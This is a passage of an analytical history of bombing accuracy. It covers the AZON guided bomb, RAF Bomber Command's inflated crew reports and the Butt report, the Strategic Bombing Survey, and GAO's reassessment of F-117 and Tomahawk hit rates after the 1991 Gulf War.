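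The same choice could distort the comparison with combat. Eaker did not report how many bombs in Italy had failed. Suppose his average included bombs whose controls had failed, while the proving-ground average excluded them. A failure rate of 46 percent, as in the first squadron's training, would raise the average deflection error from 33 feet to about 380 feet, even if every bombardier steered as well as before. At the 30 percent failure rate that Anthony and colleagues thought likely in combat, the average error would be about 260 feet. Defective bombs could therefore account for much of the apparent loss of skill, though probably not all of it.

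#### Italy, northwest Europe and Burma

The results were worst in Italy, where the Germans resisted most strongly. On May 13, 1944, four AZON bombers attacked the Avisio viaduct, which carried the railway from the Brenner Pass. German guns lined the gorge and fighters attacked the formation. The viaduct curved, and the bombers approached from a direction that gave the bombardiers no straight line to follow. Each aircraft also dropped its AZONs in a cluster steered by a single set of commands, and the bombs scattered so widely that two from one aircraft landed nearly a mile apart.

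A message the next day estimated four direct hits by AZONs. Anthony and colleagues examined a film of the attack and found only one, which they thought was lucky because a bomb crossing the viaduct at that angle had about a one in eight chance of hitting it. The film also showed a gross error by two of the ordinary bombers that followed, which released too early and dropped compact groups of bombs about 3,500 and 5,000 feet short.

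In northwest Europe, the Eighth Air Force sent AZON crews on 13 missions, but the weather kept them from dropping any bombs on five. In five attacks, one bomb in every 1.5 to 5 hit or damaged a bridge, which Anthony and colleagues judged as good as training. Two other attacks went badly, and four left too little evidence to judge. The Eighth stopped using AZON in October 1944. Its headquarters considered the bomb effective when crews used it properly, but clear weather was rare and ordinary bombing could do the jobs assigned to the squadron. Crews had also spent long periods on alert with few missions, which hurt morale.

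AZON did best in Burma, where Japanese opposition was slight. On December 27, 1944, three aircraft dropped nine bombs from 9,000 feet on a railway bridge at Pyinmana. They met no fire, and three of the bombs hit. In training, half the bombs had fallen within 1.5 feet of the line for every 1,000 feet of height. With that accuracy, a little over a third of bombs dropped from 9,000 feet would have landed within 10 feet of the line, close enough to hit the bridge, so the crews were almost as accurate at Pyinmana as in training.

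Three days later the same unit attacked road bridges that had no straight approaches, and the errors were about three times as large as in training. The bombs wove from side to side by an average of only about seven feet, so the bombardiers could still steer steadily, but they had no straight line to steer along.

The unit's mission list for the whole Burma campaign shows 50 hits from 361 AZONs, or one in seven. The unit's average deflection error was 131 feet, four times the proving-ground figure, even though it excluded malfunctions and gross errors caused by heavy cloud from that average.

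#### An average that hides two outcomes

Results for individual bridges varied far more than the average suggests. On January 11, 1945, crews in Burma hit one bridge with eight of nine AZONs. On March 3 they dropped 24 on another bridge, which was 800 feet long, and hit it once. Anthony and colleagues concluded that the errors had two peaks, because the bomb either worked as it had in training or hardly worked at all. The average error therefore describes almost none of the actual attacks, and a planner would do better to ask which conditions made the bomb work. In the Burma cases where the investigators had enough detail to explain a poor result, the target had been unsuitable.

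The differences in accuracy among the theaters fit the idea that enemy fire caused the errors, but the theaters differed in other ways too. The squadron trained for Burma had dropped 200 practice bombs, twice as many as its predecessors. It bombed from about 9,000 feet, compared with an average of 15,000 in Italy. Two AZON specialists from the United States were with the squadron for its first attacks, and its results worsened after they left. Three theaters are too few to separate the effect of enemy fire from those of training, altitude and expert help.

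#### Doubts about combat stress

In the laboratory, stress had a recognizable effect on steering. An operator who had to repeat words aloud while steering a spot of light did much worse when the controls lagged by one second, about as long as AZON's did. The operator reacted more slowly, so the spot swung farther from side to side. Anthony and colleagues expected to see wider swings in the combat films too. They found none in the films from Burma or from Avisio, where the misses were enormous.

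The investigators' preferred explanation for Avisio was that each bombardier steered early in the bomb's fall, with one or two long bursts, and then stopped so that the pilot could take evasive action. AZON crews resented having to continue their run for about 30 seconds longer than crews with ordinary bombs. If so, enemy fire changed what the crews chose to do and may not have affected their ability to steer. The investigators called this explanation "pure speculation", since they had been unable to interview any of the bombardiers.

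They nevertheless allowed a factor of two for misuse of the bomb in Italy and suggested that combat stress might explain the remaining factor of nine. Their evidence does not support so large a role for stress. The combined factor of 18 would be high if the bombs went unsteered for any reason, including dead radios and crews' decisions to stop steering. The films also covered only two days of attacks.

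Two German guided bombs also missed by more in combat than in training. Crews used the FX 1400 against heavy British warships, and their errors were 6.6 times as large as in training. With the HS 293, a glide bomb used against lighter ships in probably easier combat conditions, errors were 2.3 times as large. The increase was again larger against stronger opposition, but the HS 293 was probably also easier to steer. Anthony and colleagues recommended obtaining the German combat films because one squadron had carried out each bomb's development work, training and combat missions, so the films could have shown how that squadron's steering changed under fire.

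### What improved accuracy after 1943

Accuracy improved greatly after 1943, at least in the attacks that analysts counted. One reason was that better bombardiers did the aiming. LeMay, then a group commander in England, put his best bombardiers in the lead aircraft and had every other crew drop when they did. Westgate points out that this also reduced the number of men who needed advanced training and the demand for scarce Norden sights. Different crews' aiming errors could no longer cancel out, but the formation as a whole aimed better.

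Fighter escorts let more crews survive long enough to become skilled. Correll gives a loss rate of 8 percent per mission in early 1943 and 1.5 percent for the Eighth Air Force's bomber offensive as a whole. A crew had about a 12 percent chance of completing 25 missions at the higher rate and a 69 percent chance at the lower one. Escorts could not protect bombers from anti-aircraft guns, which, according to Westgate, caused 22 percent of the Eighth's heavy bomber losses between May 1943 and January 1944 and 63 percent from July 1944 onward. To confuse the German radar, the bombers carried jammers and dropped strips of metal foil. If the gunners also could not see the bombers, they had to fire into a general area of sky.

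Lower bombing heights probably made a large difference. In good visibility during 1944, the Eighth's B-17s put about 50% more bombs within 1,000 feet when attacking from around 16,000 feet than from 22,000, and by 1945 the Eighth was flying much lower. But some of the gain may have come from easier targets. *Flak versus Heavy Bombers* attributes the fall in average height mainly to attacks on tactical targets, such as those near the front line, and reports no appreciable change in height over heavily defended targets.

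The records of the 306th Bomb Group also make the improvement look larger than it was. The group flew 83 missions from February to June 1944, but its reports give bombing results for only 35. Of those, 30 were good or excellent, which is 86 percent of the missions with a recorded result but only 36 percent of all missions flown. At least 24 of the missions without a recorded result used radar.

The Eighth also employed operations analysts, who studied past missions to learn what had gone wrong. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* describes their work in raising accuracy between 1942 and 1944. Flak analysts calculated the relative chance of damage on each possible heading, so that planners could weigh the risk against the light and drift the bombardier would have. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from such advice, because the Eighth also introduced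 better lead crews, escorts and lower attacks during the same two years.

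## Who counted the hits, and how were the counts corrected?

In 1940 and for most of 1941, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command judged its night raids on Germany mainly by what crews reported after landing. In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared those reports with photographs from the bombers' own cameras. Only about a third of the aircraft that had supposedly attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. His findings led the RAF to work harder on navigation and pushed it toward bombing whole cities, which were easier to find than factories.

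### What the crews reported

Bomber Command had switched mainly to night raids by April 1940, because German fighters were destroying too many of its aircraft in daylight. Prewar planners had hoped for an average miss of no more than 300 yards by day, and had doubted that night bombing could do much against small targets. After the switch, planners assumed a 300-yard miss for moonlit nights too. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), found no prewar experiments that supported this assumption. Only one group of squadrons had reported on night bombing in the exercises of 1938. Its crews had practiced on ranges with lighted targets, and its staff warned that the results were no guide to attacks on an unfamiliar, unlit target after a long flight.

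The crews' reports seemed to justify the planners' confidence. On October 7, 1940, 42 bombers set out for Berlin, and 33 crews reported completing the attack. They described bombs straddling named power stations, pink and green explosions, and fires they could still see from 115 miles away. But Air Commodore Coningham, who commanded one of the bomber groups, had reported a year earlier that crews could not make out separate buildings from higher than 3,000 or 4,000 feet.

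At night, a burning wood or a German decoy fire could look much like a burning factory from the air, and searchlights dazzled the man aiming the bombs. By the end of 1940, Coningham knew of pilots who had made navigation errors of up to 100 miles but were sure they had bombed the right place. He noticed that crews who got lost on the way home were "nearly always" convinced they had found their targets.

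Senior officers had reasons to believe their own crews. On November 7, 1940, three groups attacked the Krupp armament works at Essen. The Wellington bomber crews arrived first and described continuous explosions and a target area that burst into flame. The Hampden crews, some of whom arrived before the last Wellingtons left, saw little or nothing, as did the Blenheim crews who followed. When Bomber Command's headquarters asked for an explanation, each group vouched for its own men. A staff officer in the Wellington group concluded that the Hampdens had missed Essen because of cloud. One Wellington had brought back a photograph that showed woods, but the group called the photograph "not operationally important".

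Intelligence from Germany was no better. It came from neutral travelers, leaks and secret sources. One report in October 1940 passed on an estimate that bombing had affected about 25 percent of the country's productive capacity. Arthur Harris, then a group commander, was delighted with such reports and complained that the Air Ministry's publicity department was "half-witted" for not making more of them. According to Webster and Frankland, the Air Ministry's intelligence staff drew even more optimistic conclusions from the same material than the civilian Ministry of Economic Warfare did.

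The RAF's leaders also needed good results to get more aircraft. In November 1940 the groups' navigation officers heard evidence that 65 percent of the bombers sent out were failing to find their targets. The next month Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, assured the Chiefs of Staff that half the bombers would find and hit targets as small as oil plants. Bomber Command needed a much larger force because its bombing was so inaccurate, but ministers who knew this might refuse to build one. In an April 1941 review, Air Ministry staff conceded that other services might misunderstand the limits of night bombing partly because of "an unconscious lack of honesty on our part".

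### Damage by calculation

In the summer of 1940 Portal, who then commanded the bombers, asked for an expert to judge what raids on German oil plants had achieved. D. A. C. Dewdney was given the job. He had few photographs, and those showed "disappointingly little apparent damage", so he calculated the damage from the number of bombs, assuming that each 500-pound bomb destroyed everything within 25 yards and that the average miss was 300 yards. From this he estimated that 260 bombs would destroy three-quarters of a plant covering 10,000 square yards.

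The estimate is sound if the assumptions are. For a small target at the center of a normal spread of bombs, with a mean miss of m and a destructive radius of r, the share destroyed by n bombs is roughly:

share destroyed = 1 − e^(−πnr² ÷ 4m²)

With Dewdney's numbers, this gives 76 percent. But with an average miss of 600 yards, the same damage would take more than 1,000 bombs. The calculation also assumes that every crew found the plant.

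Dewdney told Portal in September 1940 that the results so far were satisfactory. He argued that a target must have suffered in proportion to the weight of bombs dropped on it, even if photographs showed little damage. He was assuming that the bombs had hit the target, and he used that assumption to discount photographs that suggested otherwise. He also sent crews a questionnaire asking which of a plant's chimneys they had hit.

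### The first photographs

A night photograph taken as the bombs fell could show where the aircraft was, if someone could match it to a map. In January 1941 the squadrons had only 22 of the 168 night cameras they should have had. Officers also discounted some of the pictures they did get. Wellington crews took 15 photographs in mid-June 1940, and their group commander dismissed 12 of them as "not of much account". One of his reasons was that pilots had failed to find their targets, so he was treating evidence of missed targets as a fault in the photography.

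Daylight photographs of the targets were harder to dismiss. In November 1940 the RAF formed a reconnaissance flight of Spitfires, which were fast enough to photograph German targets and get away. On December 16 Bomber Command sent 134 aircraft to bomb the center of Mannheim in perfect moonlight. Crews from 102 of them claimed to have attacked and left the center in flames, and Sir Richard Peirse, who now commanded the force, sent his congratulations. A Spitfire photographed the town five days later. The bombs had done considerable damage but scattered widely, and Peirse concluded that the raid had failed in its main aim. One group commander called the pictures the first real evidence of the general standard of night bombing. Coningham admitted he had "little idea" what his own bombers were doing.

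On Christmas Eve, Spitfires photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen. Crews of 196 aircraft claimed to have dropped 260 tons of high explosive on them, but neither plant had major damage and there were few craters nearby. Dewdney told Peirse that the 300-yard assumption could not hold for at least some of the raids. He then toured the bomber stations and found that more experienced crews tended to be less confident. At every station he heard "dark hints" about other squadrons' false claims.

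By April 1941 the Air Ministry's planners had doubled the assumed miss to 600 yards, and they applied that figure only to perfect weather and good moonlight. They relied largely on one raid, an attack on an aircraft factory at Bremen on March 12. Of the 54 Wellingtons that set out, 33 reportedly bombed the factory, dropping 132 high-explosive bombs. Photographs showed 12 hits and another 28 bombs within about 600 yards, so 70 percent fell farther away. If the misses were normally distributed, the average would have been nearly 900 yards, not counting the 21 aircraft whose crews never found the factory.

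The same planners calculated how many hits 400 bombs would score on a standard oil plant:

| Accuracy assumed | Expected hits |
|---|---|
| Average miss of 300 yards | 30.8 |
| Average miss of 600 yards | 13.6 |
| Average miss of 1,000 yards | 5.96 |
| Dropped by dead reckoning over an area three miles square | 0.87 |

Dead reckoning means working out a position from speed, heading and elapsed time. Crews who navigated that way and could not see the target would need more than 400 bombs for each hit, even if every aircraft reached the right nine square miles.

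### Butt's five-mile test

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, ordered the investigation. He doubted the RAF's claims and had his own statistical staff, while Bomber Command did not yet have a research section. Butt worked in the War Cabinet's secretariat, so his career did not depend on the officers whose results he was checking.

In the first half of August 1941 he examined 633 photographs (a number he rounded to 650) from more than 500 flights in June and July. He also read the summaries that Bomber Command had compiled from its crews' reports. He then checked whether each aircraft whose crew claimed an attack had come within five miles of the target. The test was generous, because a bomber could pass it and still drop its whole load in open country. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, nearly 700 times the area of the circle with a 1,000-foot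 radius that the Americans later used to score their bombing.

| Attacks | Aircraft within five miles, out of those recorded as attacking |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

These proportions all exclude aircraft that set out but whose crews did not claim an attack. Bomber Command sent out 6,103 aircraft in the period, and 4,065 crews claimed an attack. Webster and Frankland put the number that came within five miles of the target at about 1,200, or 20 percent of those sent. For the Ruhr, about 7 percent of the aircraft sent came that close.

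Retellings often apply these fractions to the wrong group of bombers. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* applies "one in five" to bombers that reported a successful attack, but that figure is for all bombers sent. Some accounts give 5 percent for all bombers sent, which is a quarter of the correct figure. The closest match in Butt's results is for nights with a new moon, when one-fifteenth of the bombers that reported an attack would be 4.4 percent of all bombers sent, if two-thirds of those sent reported one.

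### How strong was the evidence?

Aircraft on the same raid shared the same weather, defenses and misleading fires, so the photographs were not a simple random sample. If they had been, the margin of error on the result of one in three would have been less than four percentage points either way. War History Online reports more than 100 raids. In the worst case, all the photographs from a raid would show the same result, leaving only about 100 independent observations. The margin would then be about nine points, or more if a few raids supplied most of the photographs. Butt's conclusion would still hold, but the figures for the Ruhr and the new moon are less certain because they rest on fewer photographs.

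Butt listed other possible errors himself. Nearly half the photographs were not taken at the time of the bombing, so he compared the position each of these showed with where the navigator believed the aircraft was at that moment. An aircraft might have been banking when the camera fired, and some pictures matched no identifiable place on the map.

Peirse also objected that bombers with so low a success rate could not have caused the damage "known to have been achieved". But much of the evidence for that damage came from the same crew and intelligence reports that the photographs contradicted. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, another group commander, thought that a crew might have attacked the right target without photographing it. But Butt gave credit for any position within five miles, so a crew did not need a picture of the target itself.

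Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, Peirse's senior staff officer, raised the best objections. He wrote that the weather in June and July had been unusually bad, and that a sample of about a tenth of the flights might not represent the rest, because squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Harris later said the best crews got them. Even if Saundby was right, and crews without cameras were twice as likely to come within five miles as crews with them, about 37 percent of all claimed attacks would still have missed by more than that. Bad weather cannot explain all the misses either, since only two in five attacks came within five miles even at full moon.

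Later evidence also supported Butt. On the night of October 1, 1941, Bomber Command's targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, in southwestern Germany. Webster and Frankland list 27 other places where observers reported its aircraft, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in the east.

The objections had little effect. Cherwell told Churchill that, "however inaccurate" the figures might be, they were striking enough to demand better navigation. Churchill sent the report to Portal, calling it "a very serious paper". Portal thought the figures might be wrong but agreed that the problem was real. Until then, the RAF had mostly argued about whether bombs fell 300 or 600 yards from the aiming point. Butt had shown that most crews were too far from the target for bomb-aiming to matter.

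### Cameras and analysts

Within two weeks of receiving the report, Bomber Command agreed to take as many simple night cameras as industry could supply. One group still objected to using them to check navigation, because it had been trying to persuade crews that the camera was not an "official spy". Three days later headquarters ruled that the cameras' main purpose was to confirm where each aircraft had been when it attacked.

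In September 1941 Bomber Command also set up an operational research section under Basil Dickins, a government scientist. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) records that the section later trained the analysts of the American Eighth Air Force. The section measured success by the number of bombs on target per aircraft lost. Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, describes how the scientists reconstructed a raid from the records of its aircraft, compared it with the plan and tried to explain large differences. They warned that their samples might be too small or biased. Saundby had made the same complaint about Butt's samples.

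Unlike Butt, these scientists worked inside the organization they were studying, which made them less independent but gave them regular access to the records and to commanders who could act on their advice. In July 1942 they reviewed 12 attacks on Essen and found that later crews tended to be more willing to press on through the defenses when the first crews had bombed accurately and close together. When the opening went badly, the few crews who persisted were hit hard, and the others held back. The scientists recommended flares to light a checkpoint and marker bombs for selected crews to drop on the aiming point. Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command in February, ordered his groups to study the report and brief crews from it before the next attack on Essen.

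Crews' reports were still unreliable. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, crews described the town's streets and river and were "most definite" that they had bombed it. Photographs showed that most of the bombs had fallen on forest fires and possibly decoys, and this time Bomber Command itself quickly corrected the error. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official air force history, quotes Harris's furious letter to his commanders about the photographs.

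Officers still had reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. On November 7, 1941, Bomber Command lost 37 of the 400 aircraft it sent out. Peirse blamed the forecasters, but Portal learned that they had warned of icing and thunderstorms. One station commander had therefore sent only his most experienced pilots and lost none of them. Portal and his deputy wanted to keep the papers from Churchill, partly because they feared that a deeper inquiry would weaken subordinate commanders' confidence in Peirse. The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, overruled them, and Churchill received the papers in January 1942. Peirse had left Bomber Command before Harris took over in February 1942.

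### Finding the target by radio

Most of the remedies Cherwell proposed were already under development, but Butt's findings made them urgent. Gee reached the squadrons first. A master station and two others in Britain sent out radio pulses, and a receiver in the aircraft measured the differences in their arrival times. The difference between two stations' pulses placed the aircraft on a known curve, and the point where two such curves crossed gave its position. Gee had a range of about 300 miles, and Bomber Command first used it in March 1942.

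Bomber Command's researchers estimated that Gee doubled the number of aircraft arriving over the target area. It was much less useful for aiming, because even an accurate reading only located the aircraft within a rough diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide. On April 22, 1942, 69 aircraft set out for Cologne with orders to bomb on Gee alone, and some of their bombs fell as far as ten miles away.

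Oboe, which special marking crews first used regularly in December 1942, was much more accurate. Two ground stations exchanged signals with the aircraft to measure its distance from each. One kept it on a set course, and the other signalled when to release. A pair of stations could handle only one aircraft at a time, so the crews using Oboe dropped flares or marker bombs for the rest of the force to aim at. The third aid, H2S, was an airborne radar that distinguished water, open ground and buildings.

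### A larger target and a new measure of success

These aids were not ready in the autumn of 1941, so Bomber Command could only choose targets large enough for its crews to hit. This move to area bombing had begun before Butt's report, although War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn* presents it as the report's most profound effect. The Mannheim raid of December 1940 had aimed at a town center, and a directive of July 1941 assigned crews railway yards on moonlit nights and whole cities on darker ones. Butt's findings removed most of the remaining case for attacking railway yards, which required an accuracy that hardly any crews could achieve.

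In September 1941 the Air Ministry's planners made a new calculation based on the German raid on Coventry, in which the bombers had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. They estimated that the raid had cut an "index of activity" in the city by 63 percent and that recovery took 35 days. They supposed that six such raids would put a city "beyond all hope of recovery". Dropping one ton per 800 people each month on 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants in total would take 18,750 tons a month. The planners expected only a quarter of the aircraft to attack the target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. At three tons per aircraft and 100 flights a month per squadron, this required 250 squadrons, or 4,000 heavy bombers.

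The planners had accepted that most aircraft would fail and had asked for a larger force to compensate. If they had used Butt's proportion of one in five, they would have needed 5,000 bombers. But the plan now depended on a different uncertain number, the effect of bombing on a city's work and morale.

Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that raids seemed to have strengthened British morale, and that making every bomb hit its target would be worth as much as having four times as many bombers. He also recalled that prewar estimates had led the government to provide 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties, and that it had never needed more than 6,000. (His memoirs give the number provided as 250,000.) He still accepted the bomber program because Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly. In February 1942 a new directive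 told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers.

The new aim was much harder to check, because a photograph can show damage to an oil plant but not whether workers have lost the will to work. The evidence from British cities was discouraging. The Government of Canada history reports that air raids in 1940 and 1941 had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 percent. An officer who had studied Bristol first concluded that morale was more vulnerable than factories, but he later admitted that he had been wrong and recommended attacking the factories directly.

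Bombers could also destroy much of a city without stopping its main industry. Over four nights in April 1942, Bomber Command attacked Rostock and destroyed 70 percent of its old town. The city's Heinkel aircraft works was back to full production within three days. Judged by buildings destroyed, the raids were a great success, but that measure alone would not have shown how quickly the factory recovered.

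### The Survey goes to Germany

The main outside check on American bombing, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, came only after Allied armies had entered Germany. Franklin D'Olier, the president of an insurance company, chaired the survey, which had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. It reported to the Secretary of War, so it was independent of the commanders who had run the bombing but not of the War Department, which included the Army Air Forces and had paid for the bombing.

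Survey teams often followed close behind the front to save German records, and four of their members were killed. They could not reach targets in Soviet-held territory. They produced about 200 detailed reports. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists titles on the effects of area bombing on Düsseldorf and Darmstadt, civil defense in Hamburg, the German electricity industry and a single engineering works at Mannheim. With access to a factory and its records, investigators could compare the damage with what the plant produced afterward, which they could only infer from wartime photographs. The British also sent a survey unit to Germany in June 1945, but Churchill had allowed only a modest effort.

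Inspecting targets on the ground was less useful for measuring accuracy. Bombers had attacked many targets repeatedly, and a team that arrived months later could rarely tell which raid had made a particular crater. Figures for the share of bombs that fell near the aiming point therefore depended largely on the air forces' wartime photographs and scoring. The Survey could choose which attacks to count, and its figure of 20 percent for precision targets was far below the air forces' best monthly figures. That it published such a low number is some evidence that it was not simply promoting the bombers.

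The Survey's broader conclusions were easier to dispute. It judged Allied air power to have been decisive in western Europe, but also found that German arms production kept rising until mid-1944, after years of bombing. Supporters of strategic bombing could cite the first finding and critics the second. Both can be true, because most of the bombs fell in the last year of the war, but they give different impressions of the earlier campaign.

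There is a good case that the low averages understate how well American precision bombing worked. They include misses caused by cloud as well as by poor aim. In clear weather, on attacks that had not gone badly wrong, crews put about half their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Bomber Command in 1941 got only a fifth of its aircraft into a circle with nearly 700 times the area, though it was flying at night with cruder equipment. American crews were also accurate enough to do serious damage when they attacked a target repeatedly. After they began a campaign against Germany's synthetic oil plants in May 1944, which the British soon joined, the plants' monthly output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

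The fall in fuel output shows that bombing could succeed at that level of accuracy if the air forces could drop enough bombs. It does little to vindicate the prewar forecasts, which were for results from far fewer bombs. Similar arguments apply to the British. Wakelam rejects the view that Harris was indifferent to precision and argues that his crews could bomb precisely by the winter of 1944. By then they had radio aids, marker bombs and three years of photographs showing where their bombs had fallen.

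## Did guided weapons end the gap?

Guidance cut the typical miss from hundreds of feet to a few feet, but officials and manufacturers still overstated how often the weapons worked. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Defense Department reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. Congressional auditors later estimated that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target. The difference came from canceled strikes and poorly documented hits.

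### How guidance corrects a miss

Unlike an ordinary bomb, a guided bomb corrects its course as it falls. With laser guidance, the crew points a laser at the target, a seeker in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and fins steer the bomb toward it. The bombardier could steer the AZON, a guided bomb used in 1944, only left or right, but a laser-guided bomb also corrects for falling short or long.

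The crew loads a set of coordinates into a satellite-guided bomb, which works out its position from GPS signals and sensors that track its motion. Nobody needs to keep the target in view.

Guided weapons can still fail in several ways. Cloud, smoke and even humidity can block a laser. The crew may point the laser at the wrong building, and a satellite-guided bomb that is given the wrong coordinates will fly accurately to them. Parts can also fail. If nobody can tell after a strike whether the target is destroyed, commanders may order another attack they do not need or skip one they do.

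### The F-117's hit rate

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days to drive them out of Kuwait. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the tonnage but got most of the credit. In May, the Air Force secretary said that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and that an F-117 could now do it with one. An Air Force white paper claimed that pilots had orders to hit a particular corner, vent or door, and that a bomb that hit the building elsewhere counted as a miss. These claims affected spending, and in 1993 the Defense Department cited the wartime performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs when it decided which weapons to buy.

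The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checked the claims against the military's own records. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the unclassified version of a report it had completed a year earlier, describes a much looser scoring system than the one in the white paper.

In peacetime training, the F-117 wing called any bomb that landed more than three feet from its aiming point a gross error, and it counted any drop without video as a miss. (In 1944 the Eighth Air Force had set the limit for a gross error at 3,000 feet.) During the war, analysts at the wing watched video of each night's attacks. The wing dropped both training rules and counted a hit if its officers thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. A bomb that missed its assigned bunker and hit the one next door could count as a hit.

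The wing's database listed 1,677 hits. GAO found that 535 of them, nearly a third, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information. In 360 cases, analysts had recorded a miss distance, which ranged from about 5 to 540 feet. In 96 cases there was no video, only the pilot's account, and in 69 the tape was poor or did not show the impact. In 49 cases, the analysts' remarks, such as "Hit on wrong bunker", contradicted the hit. Some hits had more than one of these problems.

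Air Force analysts were more skeptical of other pilots. When A-10 pilots claimed tanks without conclusive video, analysts credited one for every three claimed. The F-117 wing justified trusting its own pilots by saying the aircraft had shown superior accuracy, but the main evidence for that accuracy was the videos. Dewdney's reasoning about the German oil plants in 1940 was similarly circular.

GAO could not rescore the bombs one by one because some tapes were missing, mislabeled or unclear, and crews had recorded over others. Instead, it gave a range for the hit rate, from about 55 percent if every doubtful hit was discounted to the Air Force's figure of 80 percent.

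The lower limit is probably too low. Half of the hits with a recorded miss distance were within about 16 feet of the aiming point, close enough that a 2,000-pound bomb could still destroy many targets. GAO itself thought some of the doubtful hits were justified. If we keep the hits whose only problem was a recorded miss distance and remove the other doubtful ones, the rate is about 70 percent.

GAO also included in the denominator the planned strikes in which no bombs were dropped. The wing had planned 2,271 strikes but dropped bombs in only 1,702, or 75 percent. Weather stopped 412 of the other 569, most of the rest ended when the aircraft had to turn back, and enemy fire stopped none.

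| What counts as a success | Per bomb dropped | Per planned strike |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported hit | 80% | 60% |
| Hits without video problems or contradictory remarks | About 70% | About 53% |
| Only hits that GAO did not question | About 55% | 41% |

The bombing was very accurate by all of these figures. Even on the strictest count, more than half the bombs dropped were hits with supporting video and no recorded miss distance. If analysts left the distance blank because the bomb had landed on its aiming point, the CEP was a few feet at most, compared with about 1,000 feet in clear weather in 1944. But the CEP is a median, so it can be near zero even when a large share of bombs fail, and it leaves out the quarter of strikes in which no bomb fell.

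### The Defense Department's reply

The department largely accepted the correction. In comments that GAO printed, it called the 80 percent figure "exaggerated information" and said the important point was that two out of every five bombs delivered were on target, which it described as "a quantum leap in bombing accuracy". The department had conceded too much, because the 41 percent hit rate is a share of planned strikes, including those in which the aircraft dropped nothing. At least 55 percent of the bombs that were dropped hit their targets.

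Other replies were more hostile. In June 1997 The Spokesman-Review reported that Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, had called the analysis simplistic. He argued that the most complex weapons had faced the toughest defenses, so they could not be compared with older weapons. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked GAO's conclusion that expensive aircraft had not proved generally more capable than cheap ones.

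Frostic's objection is a good argument against ranking the aircraft, but it has little bearing on the F-117's hit rate, which GAO recalculated from the wing's own records without comparing it with anything else.

### Hits and destroyed targets

Lockheed, the F-117's manufacturer, claimed that on the first night 30 of the aircraft struck 37 important targets and collapsed Iraq's air defenses. The wing's database records hits on only 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets belonged to the air defense system, and intelligence analysts assessed the damage at 11 of those. They judged that two needed no further attack, eight did, and the evidence on one was inconclusive.

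Texas Instruments advertised its laser guidance kit with the slogan "one target, one bomb". GAO examined 20 targets that crews had attacked with these bombs and found that each had received at least two, and four on average. The Defense Department pointed out that most of the targets were hardened shelters, bunkers or bridges, which usually need more than one bomb even with a direct hit, and GAO agreed.

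But some of the extra bombs were wasted. At Tallil airfield, at least seven hit one bunker, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. Intelligence analysts assessed the damage to only 41 percent of the strategic targets in GAO's study, so commanders often had to decide whether to attack again without knowing what earlier attacks had done. Pilots flying high to avoid ground fire also reported that they sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck, or tell whether it had already been hit.

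The Air Force's favorite example was the nuclear research center near Baghdad. General Glosson told Congress that after a large force of F-16s had failed there with unguided bombs, F-117s destroyed three of its four reactors in a single attack. GAO found that F-117s returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs. Near the end of the war, intelligence analysts still recommended more strikes if the aim was to shut the site down completely.

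A target list can also be wrong or incomplete. The coalition fully destroyed 76 percent of the known nuclear, biological and chemical targets with damage assessments. But planners had identified fewer than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear facilities, and GAO judged that the nuclear program survived virtually intact. A hit rate counts only known targets, so even a perfect one would not have revealed the missing facilities.

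The Defense Department reported a 98 percent "launching system success rate" for the Tomahawk cruise missile. That figure probably measured only the launch, since 282 of the 288 missiles fired, or 98 percent, went on to cruise toward their targets. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent had hit. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency found that, among the missiles it could assess, about as many had failed to arrive as had hit. Others had arrived but landed too far from their targets, so the hit rate could not have been much above half. The study also used a loose definition of a hit, which included damage of any kind.

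Officials had reason to doubt the public figures long before GAO finished its work. In April 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* described classified findings that F-117s had hit their primary targets in about 60 percent of missions, compared with the 90 percent top officers had estimated. It put the Tomahawk's hit rate at slightly more than half. Manufacturers often knew less than the military. Some told GAO they had relied on hearsay, although GAO found their claims at least as accurate as many of the Defense Department's.

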